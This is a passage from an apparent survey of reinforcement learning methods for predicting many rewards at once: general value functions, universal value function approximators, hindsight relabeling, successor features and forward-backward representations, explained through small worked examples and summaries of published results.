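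A prediction's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) trained two versions of the same GVF in a walled pen in Minecraft to predict whether the agent could touch a wall in front of it. One version used the camera image. The other had a single constant input, so it could only raise its prediction after a touch had happened. The constant-input version had lower error on a standard measure, although it was useless for anticipating walls. They then used each version as the basis for predictions about touching something to the left or right. The predictions built on the constant-input version were badly wrong, but the error measure still did not show this. Kearney and colleagues suggest checking whether the features behind a prediction are relevant to it, as well as measuring its error.

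### Auxiliary tasks and automatic discovery

Learning GVFs can help an agent even if it never uses their predictions. A deep reinforcement learning agent usually has an encoder, a network that turns observations into internal features, and further layers that turn those features into actions. Designers can add outputs that predict other signals, and the errors in those predictions also train the encoder. These extra predictions are called auxiliary tasks. A well-known example, pixel control, divides the screen into a grid and trains the agent to estimate how much it could change the brightness of each cell.

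*Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) automated the choice of cumulants. A "question network" takes observations from the near future as input and outputs cumulants, and an "answer network" learns to predict their discounted sums from past observations alone. After several learning updates, the method calculates how a small change in the cumulants would have affected performance on the main task, and adjusts them to improve it. Looking only one or two updates ahead produced representations that were useless for the main task.

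One demanding test trained the encoder only on the predictions, not on the main task's reward. The resulting policies were optimal in two small grid worlds and matched a strong, normally trained agent on several Atari games. Under the same restriction, pixel control and reward prediction led to almost no learning on these Atari games. When both the predictions and the main task trained the encoder, the benefit was less consistent. On the ten games where pixel control had helped most, the discovered predictions gave large gains on six, small gains on two, and lower scores on two.

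This method has a drawback for an agent that must serve many rewards, because it keeps whichever predictions help with one reward. In the demanding test, that reward doesn't train the encoder directly, but it does select the cumulants, so the representation can still omit whatever is irrelevant to it. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) uses the same kind of discovery for trading, again guided by a main objective. Discovered cumulants may also be harder to interpret than hand-written ones, since the output of a question network may not have a plain meaning like "steps until the wall". *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) looks for cumulants tied to objects in the image, which should be closer to things people have words for.

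### One network for many goals

Each GVF is defined by one combination of policy, cumulant and continuation, so a new combination needs a new GVF. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) instead trained a single function V(s,g), where g describes the goal. In most of their experiments, a goal is a state to reach. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, and the continuation is 0 at the goal. In a deterministic world, a goal d steps away therefore has the value γ^(d−1).

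In a UVFA, the policy changes with the goal too, because V(s,g) is the value of behaving as well as possible for g. This isn't unique to UVFAs, since some of Horde's demons also learned to maximize their cumulants. But a UVFA can also estimate values for goals it never trained on by using what nearby goals have in common, whereas a GVF is trained directly on the one quantity it predicts. The UVFA's estimate for an untrained goal may be poor, and the output doesn't show whether it is.

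The values for different goals often follow a pattern. On a one-way street with numbered positions and γ = 0.9, an agent might know three values. From position 1, a goal at position 5 is worth 0.729 and a goal at position 6 is worth 0.6561. From position 2, the goal at position 5 is worth 0.81. Each value is a number for the state multiplied by a number for the goal, so the agent can calculate the value of the goal at position 6 from position 2 without trying it, as 0.81 × 0.6561 / 0.729 = 0.729.

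Most worlds need more than one number to represent each state and each goal. Schaul and colleagues use a two-stream network, in which one stream turns the state into a vector φ(s), the other turns the goal into a vector ψ(g), and the value V(s,g) is usually their inner product. To train it, they first arrange the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and find short vectors whose inner products reproduce the table. They then train each stream to output these vectors from descriptions of the states or goals. In one small grid world, this two-stage training was about ten times faster than training the whole network at once.

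In tests on unseen goals, UVFAs generalized well between training goals but much less well to a region without any. In a grid world with deadly lava, a UVFA trained on a random half of the goals also produced useful policies for the other half. A harder test used four connected rooms, with training goals in three and test goals in the fourth. There the UVFA scored only about 24 percent, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the best behavior scores 100.

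Schaul and colleagues also combined the UVFA with Horde in the game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet. They trained 150 demons, one per pellet, and then built a UVFA from 29 of them. For five pellets outside those 29, its values resembled those learned by the pellets' own demons. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024) extends the method to agents that choose among longer-lasting behaviors as well as single actions. It again predicts values accurately for unseen pellets.

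### Learning from failed attempts

Rewards for reaching a goal are usually rare. A robot arm told to slide a puck to one exact spot may fail thousands of times, earning 0 each time. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), by Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, makes these failures useful by relabeling them. If the puck ends up somewhere else, the agent stores the attempt a second time as if that place had been the goal. The transitions don't depend on the goal, so only the rewards need recalculating, and the failure becomes a successful example for a different goal. In one test, an agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. Standard deep Q-learning failed beyond 13 bits, but with relabeling it handled 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible states.

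When outcomes are random, relabeling can make an agent overestimate how often an action achieves a goal. Suppose a robot throws a ball at a hoop and scores one time in ten. Only the throws that went in are relabeled with the goal "in the hoop", so an agent that learned about the hoop only from those throws would conclude that the throw always works.

Contrastive methods do without the reward altogether. In the version Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2022, a network takes a state, an action and a possible goal, and learns to tell whether the goal is a state the agent reached later in the same attempt or a random state from the whole record. The best possible classifier recovers the ratio p(g|s,a)/p(g), where p(g|s,a) is the discounted chance of being in g later and p(g) is how common g is overall. Suppose g makes up a quarter of the record, and the chance is 0.5 after stepping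 right and 0.1 after stepping left. The ratios are then 2 and 0.4. Dividing by p(g) doesn't change which action is better, so the agent can choose actions by the ratio. Like a UVFA, the network has one stream for the state and action and another for the goal.

Contrastive training benefits from deeper networks. Reinforcement learning agents have typically used networks of two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Kevin Wang and colleagues trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers on simulated walking and object-moving tasks, without demonstrations or designed rewards. Depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. A simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself toward the goal, one with 16 layers walked, and one with 256 layers found a way over a maze wall.

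Network depth also changed the learned values. In a maze where a wall separated the start from the goal, a shallow network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even on the wrong side of the wall. A deeper network's values followed the route the agent had to take. Better goal-reaching went together with values that better reflected the maze's layout, but these tests covered only rewards for reaching goals.

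### Goals are a small part of all rewards

The lamp room has four states, so it has four goals of this kind. A reward on states can assign any number to each state, and a reward on state-action pairs can assign any number to each of the twelve pairs.

A goal state specifies where the robot should end up, but not what matters on the way. For example, the instruction "stay right, but avoid the lamp being on" could be written as a reward of 1 for each step that begins on the right, minus 2 for each step that begins with the lamp on. The best place to end up is on the right with the lamp off, and the robot could treat that state as a goal. If it starts on the left with the lamp on, it can reach the goal in two steps, either by pressing the switch and then crossing the room or by doing these in the opposite order. Both routes have a goal value of 0.9 because they are equally fast. Under the actual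 reward, pressing first has a value of 6.1 and crossing first only 5.2, because crossing first adds a step on the right with the lamp on.

Some tasks can't be described by a goal state. For example, if the robot gets a reward each time it crosses the room, it should keep walking back and forth forever.

The input g of a UVFA could in principle describe any reward. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that the hard part is finding a description that is short enough to learn from but still contains what matters about the reward. One method they review, Functional Reward Encoding, compresses a sample of states labeled with their rewards into a vector. It is trained on a mixture of goal-reaching, linear and randomly generated rewards, and success on a later task depends heavily on how well that mixture covers the task.

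*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) combines simpler value functions instead. Given n yes-or-no facts about the world, an agent learns one value function for making each fact true and one for making it false. From these 2n functions it can estimate values for 2^(2ⁿ) logical tasks. In the lamp room, with the facts "on the right" and "lamp on", four value functions would cover 16 tasks, including "on the right with the lamp off". The estimates are approximate. From the left with the lamp on, the robot is one step from being on the right and one step from having the lamp off, but two steps from having both. The two value functions would be the same if a single action did both, so they don't determine how long the combined task takes.

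Adding up goal values doesn't work either, even though every reward on states is a weighted sum of rewards for single states. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each step that begins on the left with the lamp off, and 1 for each step that begins on the right with the lamp on. If it starts on the left with the lamp off, the best value is 10 for the first reward alone and 8.1 for the second alone. These sum to 18.1, but the robot can earn only 10, because it can collect at most one of the two rewards on each step. Values for separate rewards add up under any single policy, but these two best values assume different policies.

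## Successor features

Because values add up under a single policy, an agent can work out in advance where that policy will take it and fill in the rewards later. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a table for this purpose, called the successor representation. Its entry M(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ if the agent starts in s and follows a fixed policy. In matrix form,

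M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where P contains the policy's state-to-state transition probabilities (the matrix written T in earlier formulas).

### Counting future visits

Suppose a policy moves a robot in a loop from A to B to C and back to A, and γ is 0.5. If the robot starts in A, it is there at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on, so its discounted visits to A are 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 8/7. It always reaches B one step after A and C two steps after A, so its discounted visits to B and C are 4/7 and 2/7.

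If C gives a reward of 7 and the other places give nothing, the value of A is 7 × 2/7 = 2. If the reward moves to A, the value of A becomes 7 × 8/7 = 8. The robot doesn't have to walk around the ring again to find this out, because moving the reward doesn't change the visits.

The agent can learn the table without knowing P. After a step from s to s′, it moves the row for s slightly toward one visit to s plus γ times the row for s′. This is the update for learning a value, with a visit in place of the reward, so each column of the table is a GVF. States with similar futures end up with similar rows. Dayan argued that this is the right kind of similarity for generalizing between states, and illustrated it with a navigation task.

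A world with continuous positions has too many states for a table, so the successor measure gives the expected discounted visits to any region instead. In practice, a network learns a density, which is the discounted visits to a state divided by how common that state is in the agent's data. If A, B and C are equally common, the densities from A are 24/7, 12/7 and 6/7. The value of a state is the average, over the data, of reward times density. With the reward of 7 at C, the value of A is 1/3 × 7 × 6/7 = 2, as before.

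Carvalho and colleagues describe a closely related version, the successor model, which multiplies the visits by 1 − γ to turn them into probabilities. For a robot that starts at A, these are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the chances of finding it in each place if it tosses a coin before every step and stops at the first tails. An agent with such a model can sample a place it might reach much later without simulating the steps in between.

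### Recovering the transitions

The full table contains as much information as the policy's transition matrix. Rearranging the formula for M gives

P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ.

In the ring, the rows of M⁻¹ are (1, −½, 0), (0, 1, −½) and (−½, 0, 1). Subtracting them from the identity matrix and dividing by 0.5 gives (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), the transitions from A to B, B to C and C to A. The recovery is also fairly stable. With γ = 0.9, a small error in the table grows by a factor of at most about four, measured by the largest row total. An agent with an accurate table therefore has a world model for its policy, even if no part of the agent predicts one step ahead.

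This model doesn't cover actions that the policy never takes. To cover them, the agent can also store a table M_a for each action a, which counts visits when the agent takes a once and then follows the policy. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) gives the formula for that action's transitions, P_a = (M_a − I)M⁻¹/γ. For example, if the robot can also wait, waiting once in A gives 11/7, 2/7 and 1/7 visits, and the formula correctly returns "stay in A".

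A few columns of the table are not enough to evaluate every reward. Suppose the robot stores only its discounted visits to C, which are 2/7 from A, 4/7 from B and 8/7 from C. These numbers also fit a different world, where A leads back to A two times in three and to C one time in three. A reward of 7 at C gives A the value 2 in both worlds. With the reward at A instead, the value of A is 8 in the ring but 12 in the other world, so the robot can't compute it from the stored numbers.

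### From states to features

Large worlds require some such saving, and Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed predicting features instead of states. A feature φ is a number describing a step, such as whether the agent picked up food. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted sums of these numbers:

ψ^π(s,a) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …, starting with action a in state s and following π afterwards.

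The method assumes that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ·w, where the vector w specifies the task. The value of a policy π is then Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·w. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods vary. The features count the goods, and a change in prices changes only w. If the agent is not given w, it can estimate w by fitting observed rewards to the features.

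Any single reward satisfies the assumption, because the reward itself can be a feature, but the assumption is restrictive when the same features must represent many rewards. Suppose the robot in the ring has two features, one for being in A or B and one for being in C. It can represent the reward of 7 at C exactly. For the reward of 7 at A, the closest fit assigns 3.5 to both A and B, which gives estimated values of 6 from A and 5 from B. The true values are 8 and 2. Learning ψ more accurately won't help, because the features are the same in A and B. The next section discusses how an agent might learn suitable features.

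### Choosing among old policies

Successor features evaluate old policies under a new reward, but the agent still needs a policy for the new task. Barreto and colleagues get one through generalized policy improvement, which works as follows:

1. In advance, the agent learns several policies and the successor features of each.
2. When a task arrives, the agent obtains its weights w.
3. In its current state, the agent computes ψ(s,a)·w for every action and every stored policy. This is the value of taking that action once and then following that policy.
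4. It takes the action with the highest value, then repeats the calculation in the next state.

On the strip of three squares, an agent that had stored only "always down" needed further rounds of learning when the reward moved to the top exit. An agent that has also stored "always up" makes the right move in every square immediately. If both exits give a reward of 1, it goes up from square 1 and down from square 3, earning 1 from each. Either stored policy alone would earn only 0.81 from one of those squares.

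The combined policy can also do better than every stored policy from the same starting state. Suppose a robot has one policy for fetching a cup and another for fetching a plate, and a new task rewards both. The robot first follows whichever policy has the higher value, say the one for the cup. Once it has the cup, that policy can earn no more reward, so the robot switches to the plate policy. Either stored policy alone would have fetched only one object.

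Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good, in every state, as the best stored policy there. If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, this guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). They also bound how far the result can fall short of the best possible policy. If each stored policy is optimal for some task with weights w_j, the loss on a new task w is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε),

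where φ_max is the largest length of the feature vector and min_j ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance to the nearest solved task.

With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and exact values, the bound allows a loss of up to 2 when the nearest solved task is at distance 0.1. This is useful but not tight, since no policy can earn more than 10 if w has length 1. At distance 0.5 the bound is 10, which rules out very little. The bound can also be too pessimistic. Doubling every reward changes w but not the best policy, so a task can be far from every solved task even though its best policy is already stored.

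An agent could in principle guarantee good performance on every task by solving enough tasks that every possible w is near a solved one. The number of tasks it must solve grows quickly with the number of features. If each weight lies between −1 and 1, keeping every w within 0.1 of a solved task takes at least 10 solved tasks for one feature, 100 for two and 1,000 for three.

The original experiments were small by current standards. In the first, an agent moved through four rooms toward a goal, collecting or avoiding three classes of objects. The rewards for these classes changed every 20,000 steps, and each change began a new task, for a total of 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice as much reward as an agent that used an earlier method to reuse old policies, and that agent earned about twice as much as Q-learning. Versions that learned their features from the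 first 20 tasks also did well, and reached good performance sooner than the version with ideal features.

The second experiment used a simulated two-joint robot arm with 12 target positions. The agent trained on four of them, and its performance on the other eight improved too. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had built the test tasks into the features. The experiment shows that the agent could reuse its policies for new combinations of known features, but it doesn't test rewards that the designers hadn't anticipated.

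### A reward that the stored policies miss

Generalized policy improvement can fail even when the features describe the reward perfectly. Suppose an agent chooses left or right three times and ends at one of eight endpoints. It has a feature for each endpoint and two stored policies, "always left" and "always right". A new task gives a reward only at the endpoint reached by left-right-left.

At the start, the agent evaluates each first action by assuming it will then follow either "always left" or "always right". Going left first leads to left-left-left or left-right-right, and going right first leads to right-left-left or right-right-right. None of these endpoints has the reward, so both first actions have a value of zero under both policies, and the agent has no reason to prefer the correct one.

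If the agent happens to go left first, it will succeed, because its next calculation includes going right and then following "always left", which leads to the reward. But if the task also offers a tiny reward at right-right-right, the agent goes right at the start and misses the larger reward. The values it computed are correct, but they describe what happens if the agent sticks to one old policy after its next action, and the best route requires switching again later.

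*State2vec* (2019) says the main limitation of the approach is that the resulting policy is far from optimal when every earlier task differs greatly from the new one. The loss bound is consistent with this. The vectors for two different endpoints are √2 apart, so at γ = 0.9 the bound is about 28, far more than the agent could lose here.

Storing a policy that chooses at random would fix the example, because that policy reaches left-right-left a quarter of the time after a first step left and never after a first step right. But the agent can still choose badly if left-right-left gives a reward of 1 and all four endpoints on the right give 0.5. After a first step left, the random policy earns 0.25 on average and the other two stored policies earn nothing. After a first step right, every stored policy earns 0.5. The agent therefore goes right and earns 0.5, although it could have earned 1.

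Carvalho and colleagues describe another remedy, the Option Keyboard, which lets the weights change from state to state. The agent could pursue left-left-left at the start, left-right-right after the first step and left-right-left after the second. These weights would take it to the reward using only the two original policies. However, learning to choose the weights in each state is a further reinforcement learning problem.

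### Universal successor features

*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) trains one network to provide successor features for many policies. It combines successor features with universal value function approximators (UVFAs), which take a description of the task as an input. The network computes ψ(s,a,z), where z is a task vector that stands for the best policy for that task. That policy's value under a task w, which may differ from z, is ψ(s,a,z)·w.

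An ordinary UVFA uses one vector to specify both the task and the policy. Using separate vectors, w for the task and z for the policy, lets the agent estimate how well the policy for z would do on w. On a new task w, the agent can set z = w and act directly on the network's value estimates, as it would with a UVFA. It can also set z to the vectors of its training tasks and apply generalized policy improvement over the resulting policies, with or without including z = w.

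A task can be used to name a policy because every reward function has at least one optimal policy. Any policy that always takes the same action in a given state is also optimal for some reward function, such as one that gives 0 for that action and a negative reward for all others. But a small set of features may not be enough to express such a reward, so some policies have no task vector.

When the agent sets z = w, the distance term in the loss bound disappears, leaving only the error in the network's successor features for that z. For the task with the reward at left-right-left, the agent no longer needs a stored policy that passes through that endpoint, but the network must accurately predict the successor features of a policy that may not have been in its training. If the network trained only on the tasks for left-left-left and right-right-right, its prediction is not guaranteed to be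 accurate.

Di Ventura and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a four-room grid world with 104 squares, small enough that they could calculate every source of error exactly. Universal successor features had no error from searching too few policies, but had larger errors in the successor features themselves. Separate successor features for each stored policy were more accurate, but with a fixed number of policies, the search error grew with the number of features. Both methods had the same error from rewards that the features couldn't express, and this error vanished once there were enough features. The two methods had similar total errors.

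### When the policy or the world changes

Successor features depend on the agent's policy as well as its environment. Carvalho and colleagues use a small maze as an illustration. Starting from the agent's position, the discounted number of visits to one square on the shortest path to the goal is 0.16 if the agent wanders at random and 0.66 if it follows the best policy. If the agent improves its policy, its old successor features no longer describe what it will do.

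Successor features also become outdated when the transitions change. Suppose a barrier in the ring blocks the way from B to C, so that the robot stays in B once it gets there. In a model of single steps, only the row for B has to be corrected, but in the successor table all nine entries change. For example, the visits from A go from 8/7, 4/7 and 2/7 to 1, 1 and 0. Until the robot corrects these entries, it will keep assigning A the value 2 for a reward at C, even though it can no longer reach C from A.

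Relearning the table requires experience in the right order. The basic update changes only the row of the state the robot has just left, so when the robot discovers the barrier at B, the update corrects the row for B but not the row for A. To correct the row for A, the robot then has to walk from A again, and here it can't get back to A by itself.

People show a weaker form of the same pattern. In experiments that Ida Momennejad and colleagues published in 2017, participants learned which sequences of states led to which rewards, and then either the rewards or the transitions changed. Participants adjusted better to new rewards than to new transitions, as the successor representation predicts. But they partly adjusted to new transitions even without revisiting the earlier states, so stored predictions of state visits cannot fully explain their behavior.

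*The Successor Representation as a model of behavioural flexibility* (2017) compared the successor representation with standard model-free and model-based accounts of animal behavior on three sets of experimental data, and found that it explained several kinds of flexible behavior better. One of the paper's themes is latent learning, which Tolman and Honzik observed in rats. A rat that had learned where its wandering led could estimate the value of every place in the maze as soon as it found food, without planning a route.

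In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) extend the method to changes in transition probabilities. They assume that these probabilities, like the rewards, are weighted sums of known features. Two weight vectors then describe a new task, w for the rewards and p for the transitions, and the agent combines both with its stored predictions. The result is exact only for the first step, because the stored predictions for later steps are still based on the old transitions. Their loss bound therefore has extra terms that grow with the difference between the old and new transitions and are zero when the two are the same.

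The researchers tested this method in a 3-by-4 grid world where the agent sometimes slips sideways and receives a small penalty for each step. The agent trained on four combinations of slipping probability and penalty, then faced many closely spaced combinations in between. It chose the best action in 93.6 percent of states on average, compared with 86.7 percent for universal successor features trained on the same four. However, the researchers gave the agent the true slipping probability and penalty for each test, so it didn't have to detect the changes itself.

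### Predicting rewards instead of values

Lehnert and Littman place successor features between model-free and model-based learning. They prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then learning linear successor features and multiplying them by w produces the same sequence of value estimates as ordinary model-free learning. This holds when both methods start from matching estimates and learn from the same experience. Predicting the features separately therefore does not make learning faster or more accurate while the reward stays the same.

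Linking successor features to model-based learning requires a stronger condition. An agent compresses each state into a short description, and weighted sums of that description's entries must predict both the next reward and the description's own successor features. Lehnert and Littman prove that if the descriptions sort states into groups, states can share a group under this condition only if they are bisimilar. If the condition holds for one policy that treats states in the same group alike, it holds for all such policies.

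The result is a reward-predictive representation, which lets the agent predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions. A value-predictive representation only needs to give correct values for a particular policy, such as the best policy for the current task, so it can merge states that have equal values for different reasons.

Lehnert and Littman compared value-predictive and reward-predictive representations in a grid of 100 squares, which the agent had to compress into about 50 groups. The value-predictive representation grouped far-apart corners that were the same distance from a goal, while the reward-predictive one grouped neighboring squares. Both worked for the first task. In a second task with different goals and barriers, the value-predictive representation almost always led to a poor policy, because squares in the same group now needed different actions. With the reward-predictive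 representation, the agent often found a nearly optimal policy from less data than an agent that learned about every square separately.

Predicting expected rewards still doesn't capture risk. In another example, one state leads to a reward of 0.5 at every later step, while a second has an equal chance of leading to a reward of 1 at every later step or to no reward. The expected rewards are identical, so a reward-predictive representation can merge the two states if it describes them more flexibly than by sorting them into groups. A person choosing between a safe outcome and a gamble would want to distinguish them.

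The representation also depends on the reward in the first task. Lehnert and Littman trained a representation on a combination lock with three dials of five digits each. The right dial spun at random and the reward depended only on the other two, so the representation ignored the right dial and reduced 125 states to 25. On a second lock with a new combination and the left dial turning the other way, this representation sped up learning almost as much as a hand-made simplification did. The value-predictive representation made learning slower than no simplification.

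On a third lock, the middle dial was broken and the right dial was part of the combination. The reward-predictive representation was worse than having no representation on this lock, because it had discarded the right dial, which the agent now needed.

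## Forward-backward representations and the limits of one representation for all rewards

Successor features work only for rewards that the chosen features can express, and the approach does not specify how to choose the features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed learning the features from transitions alone, together with a policy for every reward. Their method, the forward-backward (FB) representation, is a form of zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which the agent produces a policy for a new reward with no further training or planning.

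### How the method works

An FB agent describes each task by a vector z of d numbers and has two networks. The forward network takes a state, an action and z, and outputs a vector F(s,a,z). The backward network takes a state s′ and outputs a vector B(s′). Both vectors also have d numbers. Two conditions connect them:

- the policy for z always takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z;
- F(s,a,z)·B(s′) is the density of the successor measure (discounted visits to s′, divided by how common s′ is) for taking action a in s and then following the policy for z.

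When someone specifies a reward r, the agent computes z = E[r(s)B(s)], the average of reward times B over the states in its data. It then follows the policy for that z.

This policy is optimal if both conditions hold exactly. Its value is the average of reward times density, E[r(s′) F(s,a,z)·B(s′)]. F doesn't depend on s′, so it can move outside the average, which leaves F(s,a,z)·z. In every state, the policy chooses the action that maximizes this quantity, so it takes the best action according to its own value function. Any policy with that property is optimal.

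If the robot's room has no lamp and its left and right sides are equally common in the data, each density is twice the number of visits. B can then be (1, 0) for the left and (0, 1) for the right. A reward of 1 on the right gives z = (0, ½), and the policy for this z goes right and stays there. If the robot starts on the left and steps right, it makes 1 discounted visit to the left and 9 to the right, so F is (2, 18) and F·z is 9. If it first waits on the left for a step, it makes 1.9 and 8.1 discounted visits, so F is (3.8, 16.2) and F·z is 8.1. The robot therefore steps right, and 9 is the correct value for that action.

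In this example, z is the list of rewards, each multiplied by how common its state is. F is the difficult part because it has to predict the best policy's state visits for every possible list.

### Training without a reward

The agent learns from recorded transitions, each leading from a state s and action a to a next state s₁. For each transition, the training program draws a random z and an unrelated state s′ from the data. It adjusts the networks to reduce

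E[(F(s,a,z)·B(s′) − γ F̄(s₁,a₁,z)·B̄(s′))²] − 2 E[F(s,a,z)·B(s)],

where a₁ is the action that the current policy for z would take in s₁, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The first term makes the predicted visits to s′ equal γ times the visits predicted one step later. Networks that always output zero would satisfy it perfectly. The second term rules this out by raising the prediction for the state the agent is in now, which counts as a visit.

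This loss contains no reward, and the agent learns something from every transition because each one ends in some state. One transition can also train the predictions for any number of task vectors.

F and B are never unique, because rotating or stretching the coordinates of B can be offset in F without changing any policy or value. Touati and Ollivier add a second loss that keeps the components of B uncorrelated and equal in size, but this still allows rotations. A single component of z therefore has no fixed meaning, and two agents that behave identically can represent the same task with different values of z.

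### From rewards to behavior

To reach a goal, the agent can set z = B(goal). It can subtract a multiple of the B vectors of any states it should avoid on the way, or add the B vectors of two goals to reach the nearer one. Adding B vectors works, unlike adding the best values for two separate rewards, because the agent combines the task descriptions first, and F then predicts the visits of a policy for the combined task.

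The guarantee covers every bounded reward, including rewards on state-action pairs if B also takes the action as an input. It assumes that the data cover every state the agent can reach. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact FB representation exists in any finite world if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. They also prove that if the predicted densities are off by at most ε on average for every starting state and action, the policy's value is within 3ε·Rmax/(1−γ) of the optimum, where Rmax is the largest reward in absolute size. With γ = 0.9, the densities average 10, so an error of 1 percent of that average is 0.1. If Rmax is 1, the best possible value is 10, and the bound allows a loss of up to 3.

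In experiments, FB agents learned to reach goals in two mazes, with a simulated robot arm, and in the game Ms. Pac-Man. Performance on the arm and the game rose with d, the number of dimensions in the representation, and the best FB agents matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. About 100 dimensions were enough for Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent saw only the screen. The same agents handled forbidden states and pairs of goals, although the researchers showed only example paths for these tasks and did not score them.

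### Rewards that the features miss

Agents in large worlds must use far fewer dimensions than there are state-action pairs. Suppose a robot lives in a corridor of three squares, all equally common in its data. It can step left or right, and a step into the wall at either end leaves it in place. The robot has two features, with values (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) from left to right along the corridor, so B is (1, 1) on the left square, (1, 0) in the middle and (1, −1) on the right.

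A new task gives a reward of 1 at each end and −2 in the middle. The first component of z is (1 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0, and the second is (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0. Every action then has F·z = 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer one over another, just as if there were no reward. Yet waiting at one end would earn 10, while walking back and forth between that end and the middle would earn about −4.

For other rewards, z loses only part of the information. A reward of 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere gives z = (⅓, 0), the same as a reward of ⅓ everywhere, so the robot can't tell that only the middle square has a reward. A reward of 1 on the left square and 0 elsewhere gives the same z as rewards of 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6 from left to right. The left square still has the highest reward, so the robot still goes left.

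Training tends to drop the fine pattern first. If the robot in the corridor moves at random, its table of discounted visits combines three patterns: the constant (1, 1, 1), the left-right difference (1, 0, −1), and the difference between the ends and the middle (1, −2, 1). At γ = 0.9 their strengths are 10, 1.8 and 0.7. The most accurate approximation with two features keeps the first two and drops the third, which is the reward the robot missed. FB has to fit many policies at once, but Touati and Ollivier expect it to favor large-scale patterns in a similar way. In a four-room maze, their agent with 25 dimensions often stopped next to its goal.

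A few dimensions can still be enough for a restricted set of tasks. For example, suppose an agent on a ring of 12 positions, like the hours on a clock, can stay or move one position either way. If B is the position's coordinates on the clock face and F is the coordinates of the position the action leads to, F·z is highest for the action that brings the agent closest to the goal, so two dimensions are enough for all 12 goals. But with equal rewards at 12 and 6, the coordinates cancel and z is 0. Touati and Ollivier give the general version of this construction but could not show that training would find it.

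### How many dimensions an exact representation needs

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that the number of dimensions that Touati and Ollivier showed to be sufficient is also necessary. For any policy, the table of discounted visits between state-action pairs is invertible, so its rank (the number of independent rows) equals the number of pairs. A product of F and B with d dimensions has rank at most d, so an exact representation needs at least one dimension per pair, or 12 for the lamp room. A world with continuous positions would need infinitely many, and larger networks don't help if d stays finite.

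They also prove that with fewer dimensions, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal values. In the corridor, for example, multiplying the missed reward by 1,000 raises the best value from an end to 10,000, but z and the predicted value are still 0. This is consistent with the earlier error bound, which grows with the size of the reward.

But a large error in value need not cause a bad choice. Suppose the robot's two features are the left-right difference and the ends-middle difference, without the constant. A reward of 1,000 on every square then gives z = 0 and a predicted value of 0, although the true value is 10,000. This error is harmless because the robot earns the same whatever it does. Predicting the visits exactly would take three features, but these two distinguish any two rewards that differ by more than a constant, so in principle they are enough to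 choose well for every reward on the three squares. The result of Zheng and colleagues rules out exact prediction with few dimensions, but it doesn't show how often the missing information would change what the agent should do.

### A circle in the training

Zheng and colleagues identify a second problem, which remains even when d is large enough. F determines the policy for each z, and that policy determines the visits F should predict, so improving F can change its target. When an agent evaluates a fixed policy, every exact update multiplies the error by at most γ, which guarantees that the estimates converge to one answer. The FB update lacks this property, and Zheng and colleagues leave open whether it converges for some other reason.

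In one test of FB, the agent starts in one of three states and can stay there or move to either of the others, which it can never leave. After 100,000 training steps, the predicted densities still had an error of about 0.04, and the policies still differed slightly from the best ones. Adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number shouldn't change which policy is best, but these changes also affected the agent's predictions in ways they shouldn't have.

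Their alternative, one-step FB, removes z from the input of F and takes the next action a₁ from the recorded data instead of from the policy for z. F then describes a single fixed policy, the one that gathered the data. Given a new reward, the agent computes z as before and chooses the action with the highest F(s,a)·z. In the three-state world, the errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 steps. The comparison is uneven because one-step FB predicts only one policy's visits, which is easier.

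The agent is not guaranteed to be optimal, because it improves on the recorded behavior only once. If its data came from random choices, for example, it would go right and miss the larger reward at left-right-left, as the agent with a stored random policy did. More generally, Di Ventura and colleagues point out that data covering every state and action are not enough to guarantee optimality, because the agent evaluates each action by what the recorded policy would do next.

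Even so, one-step FB often did better in practice. Zheng and colleagues compared it with FB and five other methods in 10 simulated domains, which included walking robots, mazes and robot arms. They report an average gain of 24 percent in zero-shot performance, and an average score 1.4 times that of FB. Results varied widely by domain, and one-step FB was best or close to best in five of the 10. The score for a four-legged robot rose from 246 to 645, but one-step FB scored lower than FB on a two-legged walker and in a maze with teleporters. On a cube-moving task it scored 3, against 30 for a method that learns distances between states.

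### Which features to keep

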